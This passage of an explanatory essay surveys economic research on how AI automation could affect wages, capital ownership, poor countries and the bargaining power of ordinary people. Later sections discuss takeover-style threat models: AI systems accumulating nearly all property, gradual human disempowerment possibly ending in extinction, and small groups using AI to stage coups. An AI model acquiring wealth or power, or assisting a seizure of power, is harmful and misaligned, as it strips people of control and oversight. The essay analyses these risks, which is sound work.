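They set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. They estimate that cognitive labour is about a third of GDP, so making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones's essay includes a similar calculation in which cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19%.

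The same assumptions can show what happens to wages. Suppose an economy has an output of 90, of which office workers, manual workers and owners of capital receive 30 each. AI makes office work free, and output rises to about 107. Office tasks now earn nothing, so manual workers and owners get about 53 each. Manual workers are nearly 80% better off because their work now limits output, but total wages have fallen from 60 to about 53.

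That assumes the office workers stop working. If they all took manual jobs instead, and the amount of equipment stayed the same, output would rise to about 133 but total wages would drop to about 22. This is a worst case, since firms would buy more equipment and some office workers would retire or find other work. But it shows that a weak-link job pays well only while few people can do it.

#### Which tasks machines take over

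In a May 2026 talk, Jones pointed out that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, and that they earn more. Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, since AI would soon read scans better. But radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and automating 75% of a job's tasks can make the other 25% more valuable. Uber drivers are in a different position, because a self-driving car does the entire job.

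Wages depend on which tasks are automated as well as how many. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that automating the simple parts of an occupation raises pay, because the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people qualify, while automating the expert parts lets more people in and lowers pay. For example, if AI drafts a law firm's routine letters, its lawyers spend their time on harder cases, but if AI does the legal reasoning and leaves the letters, almost anyone can do the remaining work.

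Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, adds that automation helps workers when machines are far better than the people they replace, because prices then fall sharply. A call centre that replaces a $20-an-hour clerk with a $19 machine puts the clerk out of work and saves customers almost nothing. If the machine costs 20 cents, customers can spend the $19.80 saved on other things, some of which people still make. His worst case, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, is mediocre AI rather than superintelligence. His argument is plausible for the transition, but it offers no reassurance about full automation, because machines would then make those other things too.

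These differences between jobs are one reason to be wary of average wages. In every scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, including one with GDP 32% higher by 2030, pay grows more slowly in cognitive occupations than it would without AI, and faster in other occupations.

#### How long weak links last

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their previous trend. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry, growth accelerates sharply and could reach 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows for, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

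The historical evidence supports Jones, since electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and US growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. But the historical estimates come from periods when machines took over more tasks slowly, so they can't show how fast AI will take over the remaining ones. Given how quickly AI learned to code, the slower simulation already looks too slow for cognitive work, though it may not be for nursing or plumbing.

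The long-run result for wages depends on what happens to the last few tasks that machines can't do. If machines can never do 3% of all tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and workers receive nearly all income, although growth becomes very slow. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. If the fraction of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital and labor keep close to their current shares. In the slower simulation, growth and incomes look the same in all three cases for the next 75 years.

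### Can people still earn a living when machines can do everything?

#### Comparative advantage

Amodei expects comparative advantage to keep people in work during the transition, and some optimists think it would still do so after full automation.

Restrepo explains why this is weaker than it sounds. If AI did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, only AI's part would keep growing. The human part would become so scarce and expensive that firms would use compute for that work too. Similarly, when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country makes both goods and its costs set the prices.

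Comparative advantage ensures that human work is worth something. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument, in which a person who frees up compute is useful as long as that compute has other uses. But if the compute that replaces a worker costs $2 an hour, that worker can have a full-time job at $2 an hour and be unable to pay the rent. A forecast that everyone will have a job therefore doesn't imply that everyone will earn enough to live on. That also requires compute to stay expensive relative to the cost of living.

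#### Demand for human services

People want some things because a person provides them. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, predicts in *What will be scarce?* that AI will make commodities cheap and shift spending and jobs to a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what the customer pays for. Imas compares this to the move of 40% of American workers from farms to factories and offices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists examples such as doctors who make house calls and tutors who know the children they teach.

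Two mechanisms could drive the shift. The first is Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians as it did 200 years ago, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. The second is that people spend a larger share of their income on human services as they get richer. Velikov, in *What Will Be Scarce?*, identifies this second mechanism as central to Imas's claim.

Keeping total wages steady would not take an absurd amount of spending on human work. In the first 100-household country, wages stay at $6 million if 12% of the $50 million income after AI is spent on work that only people can do. If the country reinvests half its output in machines and data centres, that spending is 24% of what households consume. It is less clear who would buy this work. If the 90 working households spend their own pay on machine-made goods, the ten owner households have to spend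 $600,000 a year each on the workers' services, about 14% of their income. They can afford it, but they may not want that much tutoring and personal training. If they don't, workers will compete for too few customers and drive down their own pay.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI was as good as the best in the world, never got tired and knew the patient perfectly. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. His argument is strong when people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but weaker for a concert, a football match or a friend's wedding, where even a perfect imitation would not give people what they came for.

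Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when full automation was technically possible. But the jobs might not stay human, because leaving verdicts to people becomes hard to defend if AI judges are clearly fairer, and customers may eventually be unable to tell a robot from a person. Reserving a lot of work for people also lowers output. In the baseline AGI scenario, slowing automation from year 14 keeps wages rising, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

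#### Rising pay with a shrinking share

Wages may rise even if workers' share of income falls. If AI also does the research, technology improves faster, and an hour of human work produces more even when a machine could do the same work. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year and technology by 10%. Under Restrepo's equations, wages then grow by 10% a year and output by about 40%. By the time wages have doubled, output is more than ten times as large.

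This is an excellent result by the standard of absolute income, and it is the most credible way for wages to keep rising after full automation. It requires that research keep producing gains and that shortages of land, energy or minerals not stall them. Wages would also have to keep up with rents, which could rise with total output where land is scarce.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

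Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, and some of them are testable before full automation arrives.

| Prediction | What it depends on | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages keep rising (Korinek and Suh, slow automation) | Hard tasks never run out, and machinery accumulates faster than they disappear | People who lose tasks to AI move to work that machines cannot do, for similar or better pay |
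| Wages collapse (Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios) | Human abilities have a ceiling that machines soon reach | People compete with machines on price for the same tasks |
| Computing costs cap wages (Restrepo) | Enough compute can replace any worker | Pay in exposed jobs falls along with the cost of running AI |
| Weak links protect wages (Charles Jones) | Tasks are strong complements, and some essential ones resist automation | Automated services take a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper |
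| Human services replace lost work (Imas) | Richer people want more from other people | Customers pay extra for a person when an equally good AI is available |

*Don't write off human labor yet* argues that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour will probably decide who is right. Economists can estimate a related elasticity, the one between tasks (σ), from spending patterns. Suppose the price of legal research falls by 90%. If σ is 0.3, clients buy only twice as much of it and their spending on it drops by 80%, which leaves more money for tasks that people still do. If they buy 20 times as much, spending doubles, and the owners of the machines take a growing part of the total. The record so far supports Jones, because computing became vastly cheaper while information technology remained a small share of the US economy, below about 5%. But those computers needed people to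 operate them, so the pattern may not hold for AI agents that work alone.

Rising wages are weak evidence that workers will keep gaining from automation, because wages can rise until shortly before they collapse. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of machinery per worker and strongly complementary tasks, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of the work, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91% of it.

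Occupations where AI takes over every task are more informative. When self-driving cars can do all of a taxi driver's work, the displaced drivers might find jobs that machines cannot do and that pay as well, as Korinek and Suh's slow case implies. If they instead keep driving and cut their fares to match the robotaxis, the cost of running a machine already limits what they earn. One occupation would prove little, since drivers could be unlucky while nurses prosper, but pay falling this way in several unrelated occupations would be a serious warning.

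## Working out who owns the returns, within and between countries

When the labour share shrinks, a larger share of income goes to the owners of machines, software, data centres and land. Whether most people lose out depends on how much of that capital they own. If every household held an equal stake in all of its country's businesses, wages could fall to zero and everyone could still get richer. An assessor therefore needs to know who owns capital now, whether ownership is likely to spread or concentrate, and which countries the owners live in.

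The fullest case for expecting ownership to become concentrated is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell, now head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They predict that once machines can replace all labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute on a large scale. They don't predict when machines will be able to replace all labour.

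### Why inequality from capital used to correct itself

Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. He argued that only shocks, such as a major war or a reckless heir, break up fortunes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that wealth will probably concentrate this way in the future.

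In the past, capital needed workers to be productive. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital, each unit earns less, while workers become scarcer relative to capital and better paid. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.5. If all the owners double their capital, output rises to 125. Wages rise to about 94, but the owners' income falls to 31 because each machine earns less than half of what it did before.

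Most of the evidence supports this account. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the US. They also point out that growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries. If machines could already replace workers, saving alone would keep an economy growing, and every improvement in machines would speed up that growth.

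Full automation removes the correction, because an extra machine no longer needs a worker to be useful. Suppose that in the same economy each unit of capital keeps earning the same amount, however much capital there is. Doubling the capital then doubles the owners' income to 80 and leaves wages at 60. With ten times the capital, the owners receive 400 and the labour share drops from 60% to 13%. Nobody's wage has fallen, but the owners have received the whole gain.

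### Who owns capital now

The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The US is more unequal than other rich countries, but wealth has been more concentrated than income in every country and period on record. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the US income Gini would rise to about 0.75, above the record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

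People hold different mixes of assets, however, and company shares are far more concentrated than wealth as a whole. In 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of 0.9, and the true value is probably well above that, since holdings within the top 1% are also very unequal. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all.

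The table shows the effect of this pattern in the first 100-household country, where total income rises from $10 million to $50 million while each household's wages fall from $60,000 to $40,000. In the original example, 90 households owned nothing, but the table divides all income from capital in the same proportions as American shareholdings.

| Households | Share of capital | Income of each before AI | Income of each after AI |
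|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54% | $2.2 million | $24.9 million |
| Next 9 | 39% | $233,000 | $2.0 million |
| Next 40 | 6% | $66,000 | $109,000 |
| Bottom 50 | 1% | $60,800 | $49,200 |

The bottom half lose about a fifth of their income. The next 40 households own very little of the total but still gain 65% on average. A household in that group breaks even with about a third of the group's average holding, so those nearest the middle may still lose. Whether most people end up worse off therefore depends on what households around the median own. The example also leaves out claims on the state, such as public pensions, which can matter more to these households than shares do.

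#### Why homes gain little

Many people near the middle own a home and little else. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is one of the worst assets to own when automation takes off, because it does not help produce computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not bid for it as they might for a beautiful beach.

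A typical US house does not include much valuable land. The median one costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which wears out, and, in a city, from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both sources of value to matter less and less.

A bungalow outside Kansas City is a very different asset from a flat in central Paris, but owning even the bungalow protects a family from rising rents. An assessor can therefore count a home as protecting the family's living standard, but should not expect it to give the family a share of the returns from AI.

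### Private companies and unequal returns

Rich investors can also earn more on each dollar. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Some of the costs of investing are also the same however much is invested. If it costs $100,000 to find out whether a young technology company is sound, that is 0.1% of the money of someone investing $100 million, but ten times the money of someone investing $10,000.

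This matters more when companies stay private, because most people cannot buy their shares. Trammell and Patel report that among American companies outside finance, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of know-how and proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which lose some of their value when a company publishes the details. They add that extreme inequality would give companies less reason to go public, since ordinary savers would have little money to invest.

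The essay's example is out of date. It said that an American could not hold xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, directly in a 401(k) retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Index funds and 401(k) plans will give many Americans a stake over time (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

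That stake is small so far. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), $81.3 billion is only about 5% of the company. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares on offer were for individual investors, which is roughly 1% of the company. The public can now share in Anthropic's future growth, but the rise to $1.5 trillion had already enriched its founders, employees and private backers.

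Trammell has become fairly relaxed about private markets. When Patel interviewed him and Imas in June 2026, Trammell said that private firms made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that he expected access to private markets to keep widening. The very unequal ownership of listed shares is therefore a firmer basis than private markets for the argument that returns will be concentrated, because opening a market does not help people who have no savings to invest.

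### How the gap widens over generations

Even if everyone could buy the same investments, differences in saving would make wealth more unequal, and fast growth would speed this up. Suppose one family reinvests 90% of its investment income and another reinvests 60%. At a return of 5% a year, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's grows by about half in 30 years. At 30% a year, which is conceivable in a fast-growing automated economy, the ratio grows ninefold, although both families end up richer than they would at 5%.

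Family fortunes have stayed in check because young people save out of their wages, founders of new companies overtake old money, and heirs squander what they inherit. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to weaken the first two, because wages will be a negligible source of wealth and the entrepreneurs will be AI systems that somebody owns. Heirs could still squander a fortune, but they could never earn it back by working, so rich families would have more reason to put their money in trusts. Charitable foundations could also grow without limit, because American law generally makes them spend only 5% of their assets a year and they might earn several times that.

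Who ends up owning wealth also depends on how much risk people take. Among equally thrifty people with the same opportunities, almost all wealth eventually goes to those who follow something close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, following the rule means staking a fifth of one's wealth. The wealth of people who stake much less grows too slowly to keep up, and people who stake everything soon lose it all.

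Imas doubts that the rich will keep accumulating. He said that industrialists in the past wanted admiration, and that they spent their fortunes on things like libraries. Trammell replied that a few exceptions would be enough, since people who never tire of accumulating save more and eventually own most of the wealth. He thinks such people have always existed, but that their heirs and foundations spent the money. The long-run forecast therefore depends heavily on the tastes of a few people, and on whether they can stop their heirs from spending the money.

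Astral Codex Ten summarises a milder version of the forecast. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, and today's distribution of wealth freezes instead of becoming steadily more unequal. This makes little difference to people who start with nothing, because they have no capital to grow in either version.

### Whether capital's share would keep rising

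The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both Trammell and Patel's forecast and their proposed remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but argues that it reaches 100% only in extreme cases, where machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever.

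Endless accumulation requires high returns. People save only if they earn something for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and they also have to replace machines that wear out or become obsolete. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year. The next machine would then have to earn 33% a year, no matter how many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%. Rapid progress encourages accumulation by making machines good substitutes for workers, but it also discourages accumulation by making last year's machines obsolete.

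Whether capital receives 80% of income or nearly all of it makes little difference to inequality, but it can be decisive for living standards. If capital's share in the 100-household country ended at 80% instead of 92%, total wages would be $10 million, and even households that owned nothing would earn $100,000, two thirds more than before AI. An assessor who uses absolute income as the main standard should therefore forecast where capital's share will settle, not only its direction.

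#### Who bears a capital tax

Albrecht also objects that workers may end up paying a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax, and the government takes half of all capital income. Machines now have to earn 8% before tax, so firms stop buying those that would earn between 4% and 8%. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and earn lower wages. The more easily machines can replace workers, the more the tax shrinks the stock of machines. An agreement between governments would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing it.

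Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would slow growth, and would slow it more in an automated economy than today. They think the tax is worth accepting slower growth for anyone who wants to limit inequality. In a note added in January 2026, they acknowledge that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would not discourage saving. But they say it would still let ownership of capital become completely concentrated.

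Much of the disagreement is about timing. Albrecht's argument applies to the decades when wages still depend on how much machinery people work with. Once production needs no workers, having fewer machines no longer lowers workers' productivity, and people without capital live on whatever the tax pays for. The same tax could therefore hurt workers during the transition and be their main source of income afterwards.

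### Whether owners would keep what they own

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their premises, but he objects to the premises, several of which are unstated. The forecast assumes that humans survive and remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions when AI is far smarter than they are, and that the law protects property without limit, even if someone owns a galaxy.

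He doubts all of this. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they will be the best investors. If they aren't, he thinks they will find it hard to trade, and the property system may stop working. He also finds it odd that an essay calling for heavy taxes on property assumes that property is sacred.

Trammell and Patel say their essay explores what follows if capital drives growth and does not try to cover every implication of AGI. They answer part of the objection by arguing that ordinary people could keep enough power to demand a say in the laws. Their forecast is therefore conditional, which is a reasonable way to study inequality, but it is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

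Distributional risk includes humans taking property from one another, though not a future in which AI systems take everything from humans. A government that seized a trillionaire's shares and divided them up would make most people richer, while one that cancelled pension funds' holdings would make most people poorer. Weak property rights do not necessarily favour the majority, because small savers have fewer lawyers and less influence than large owners.

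### Whether new industries would break up old fortunes

Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, often without violence, because the new wealth came from factories and railways and most of it went to newcomers. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects today's owners to lose their dominance in the same way. Buying a share of everything would have preserved the aristocrats' position, but this is hard even now, because much of the growth comes from companies that are too new to be in any index or that finance themselves from their own profits.

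If newcomers capture 1% of the economy in each round of growth, dilution reduces the original owners' share to half after 69 rounds. Beren thinks that existing owners probably keep less than half of the economy in each round. If they kept exactly half, the original owners would have 3% after five rounds. Faster growth shortens the time between rounds, so the dilution happens sooner.

A related argument is that AI will make skilled work cheap, so that value moves to whatever remains scarce, such as advanced chips, electricity and rare minerals. A family that made its money in shopping centres might then lose out to one that owns power stations. But chip factories and power stations are also capital, and a rich family can sell one kind of capital and buy another. In the June interview, Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires today if they could have put their money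 into index funds, which did not exist at the time.

Patel worries that indexing is becoming harder again as the gains concentrate in a few companies, but Trammell thinks it is already not that hard. If Trammell is right, old fortunes could last longer in an AI boom than they did in the Industrial Revolution.

Turnover among the rich does nothing for those who own no capital, and this matters more to most people. Ordinary people gained from the rise of industry because factories needed workers, and full automation would remove that need. In Beren's version, the newcomers among the rich are AI systems that build up their own wealth, rather than people who were once poor. Beren expects people who start with substantial capital and invest it well to become much richer in absolute terms, even as their share of the economy shrinks. He also thinks it plausible that some of the surplus would reach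 almost everyone, but this would depend on welfare states and other transfers.

### How poor countries have caught up

Cheap labour has been the main advantage of poor countries. Suppose a clothing factory earns $6 million a year after paying for materials and employs 100 people. In a country where workers earn $40,000 a year, wages total $4 million, leaving $2 million for the owner. Where they earn $4,000, wages are only $400,000, leaving $5.6 million. Investors therefore have good reason to build in the poorer country, and wages there rise as more of them compete for workers.

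A poor country can grow by importing modern machines and methods instead of inventing its own, although this takes institutions and education that many countries find hard to build. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years.

According to Trammell and Patel, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this kind of catch-up will end when capital can easily replace labour. A clothing factory without workers leaves its owner the same $6 million wherever it is, apart from differences in costs such as electricity and transport, so investors no longer have a reason to seek out low wages. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. A country that started with a twentieth of America's capital per person would continue to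 have about a twentieth of its income per person.

That could still mean large gains. If both economies grew tenfold, people in the poorer country would on average be ten times richer than today, though the gap in dollars would also be ten times as wide. Judged by absolute income, this would be a success, but only if the poorer country's own capital were spread widely enough for most people there to share in the gains.

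The advantage of cheap labour should also fade at different times in different places. A robot that costs $5 an hour saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $20, but not one who earns $2. Low-wage countries could therefore keep their factories for some years after automation has transformed rich countries. Low wages protect remote services such as call centres less, because software is already much cheaper than robots.

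### Who owns the AI industry

A few companies in a few countries own most of the AI industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which develop many of the most capable models, are all American, while Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download. The supply of computing power is concentrated too. In the June interview, Patel said the most important parts of the supply chain outside the US are South Korea's high-speed memory, Taiwan's chip factories, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

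More than three quarters of the world's people live outside the countries that own the leading AI companies and their main suppliers: the US, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Only about 4% live in the US.

The location of a data centre is a poor guide to who profits from it. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because energy is plentiful there, but much of the return goes to shareholders elsewhere. Foreigners can also own shares in American companies. Japanese individuals bought $2.2 billion of the shares SpaceX sold in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX raises $75B in largest IPO ever, Japan gets $2.2B*). That was about 3% of the offering, and Japan is a rich country whose people have savings to invest.

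Owning the AI companies may matter less than using their products. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit. Like electricity, railways enriched their users more than their owners, with most of the gains going to people who shipped goods. Imas thinks downloadable models could determine which pattern AI follows. If they stay only six to nine months behind the best models, everyone soon gets access to nearly the same ability. Chinese models are currently at least that close.

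Companies with access to a model may still lack the computers to run it. A company in Lagos can download a Chinese model for free and still have to rent foreign chips to serve its customers. Cheap models would spread the gains from AI more widely, but they would not by themselves restore the demand for low-wage labour that drove catch-up growth.

### What other countries could do

Countries with oil, minerals or plenty of sunlight can sell what AI needs. But income from all natural resources is only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs that this share is rising. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oilfield, they would probably not receive much more than that share for a long time. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

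The 5% figure limits how far such countries can catch up, but not how rich they can become. If the world economy grew tenfold, 5% of it would equal half of what the world produces today. Resources could also become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the available land.

Countries without valuable resources could invest in the AI economy before their workers lose their advantage. Trammell suggests a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or subsidies that help citizens buy shares. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a state that owns shares receives dividends wherever the company operates, but can tax only business done on its own territory. A large fund may also be able to invest in private companies that are closed to individual savers.

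Suppose a country with an average income of $2,000 saves $100 per person each year for ten years. If the fund earns 5% a year, it ends up with about $1,260 per person and yields $63 a year, about 3% of the original income. If AI pushes returns to 30%, the fund grows to about $4,260 and yields almost $1,280 a year, nearly two thirds of the original income. The plan therefore works best in the futures where workers are most likely to need it, provided that the country starts early and the fund holds the assets that gain. Saving $100 a year is also a lot to ask of people who live on $2,000. Patel doubts that Nigeria owns much of Anthropic or SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, and an index of large American companies might miss many of the companies that gain.

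Trammell would put investment ahead of retraining, because AI could arrive too quickly for schools to keep up, but he would do both in case progress is slow. Patel is sceptical of retraining, since bad schools are one reason some countries are poor. Imas is more hopeful that poor countries could skip a stage of development, and notes that mobile banking is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany.

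A country has less control over its foreign investments than over its own mines. A Nigerian fund with shares in American companies depends on American courts and tax laws, and Nigerians cannot vote in American elections. If Congress taxed AI profits heavily and paid the proceeds to US residents, typical American families could gain at the fund's expense. An assessor should therefore treat foreign holdings as less secure than domestic ones and not count redistribution inside the US as a gain for the rest of the world.

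## Judging whether those in power would keep sharing

If wages shrink and a few people own most of the capital, everyone else depends on owners and governments to pass on some of the returns. In the first 100-household country, the owners could easily afford the $1.8 million a year that would restore everyone else's old income. But they might not keep paying once they no longer needed the people who receive the money.

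### Why it matters that the powerful need people

Governments and elites have long needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. People can refuse to do these things, and the threat of refusal has helped them win higher wages, schools, pensions and votes. If AI does the work, generates the taxable profits and runs the security forces, refusal would do little harm to those in power. Whether they share the gains would then depend on their goodwill and on institutions such as elections and courts.

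A tax strike shows how much leverage people could lose. Suppose the government of the 100-household country taxes all income at 30%, and the 90 households that live on wages stop paying.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue before the strike | $3 million | $15 million |
| Amount the 90 households withhold | $1.62 million | $1.08 million |
| Share of revenue lost | 54% | 7% |
| Revenue left | $1.38 million | $13.92 million |

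The government loses more than half its budget before AI and has to negotiate, but after AI it still has more than four times its original budget.

Military technology can shift bargaining power in the same way. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it. That elite dominated the battlefield and centralised power. Iron later armed whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. Drago and Laine worry that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless.

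Being useful to the powerful has never been enough by itself to secure a share of the gains. Medieval lords depended on peasants, and plantation owners on slaves, without sharing much with either. Trammell and Ho describe a more careful version of the argument that the powerful share with people whose work they need. In this version, industrial technology made it worthwhile to teach people to read and bring them together in cities, where they could also organise strikes. An assessor should therefore ask both whether anyone needs people's work and whether people can act together to withhold it.

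### Three ways people could lose influence

#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account, distinguishing two reasons why societies roughly serve the people in them. The first is that people steer society deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that companies and governments can't function without people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

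Kulveit and colleagues trace what happens as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. If their wages disappear, companies have less reason to produce what these people want. In culture, ideas used to need human communities to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI could spread ideas without those communities, which would remove that limit.

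States depend on people to provide revenue and enforce their rule. Even totalitarian governments rely on police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, people might need its help to understand their rights.

Problems in one area can worsen the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so win laws and public attitudes that favour further replacement. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it controls those people's income and no longer relies on them for funding.

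This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't. In the milder version, people stay rich but have little say, while in the extreme version they struggle to afford food and energy in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence or even extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

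#### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and weakens the second. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer benefits from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools.

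In this account a human elite remains in control, at least for a while, so it fits the definition of distributional risk more closely than the extreme version of gradual disempowerment does. Drago and Laine expect this outcome unless people change the incentives. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the mechanism seriously but calls the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very severe outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring unprecedented freedom.

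#### A deliberate seizure of power

The third possibility is that a small group uses AI to take over a country. *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to try, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. A leader whose AI systems could do both jobs would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

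A coup is sudden and deliberate, whereas the other two processes could unfold legally over decades. The three can also overlap, since a public that has already lost its leverage is less able to resist a coup. Adding their probabilities together will therefore count some futures twice.

### What happens in states that live on oil

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of these arguments. Political scientists call them rentier states, because the government's money comes from a resource rather than from its citizens' work. The "resource curse" is the disputed finding that such countries end up worse governed or poorer than others.

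Countries with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty. These figures come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

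So it is a mistake to treat all oil states as failures. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's health record. But if Oman's rulers shared because they feared an uprising, their example gives little reason to expect the same from a government that AI protects from uprisings. Omanis also received public services without gaining the power to vote out the sultan.

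#### The statistical evidence

Comparing two countries can't prove much because they can differ in too many ways. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. When Ross wrote, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

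Bad government might conceivably cause dependence on oil, rather than the other way round. Ross replies that companies explore less in autocracies and war zones, so if there were no resource curse, badly governed countries should have less known oil than others.

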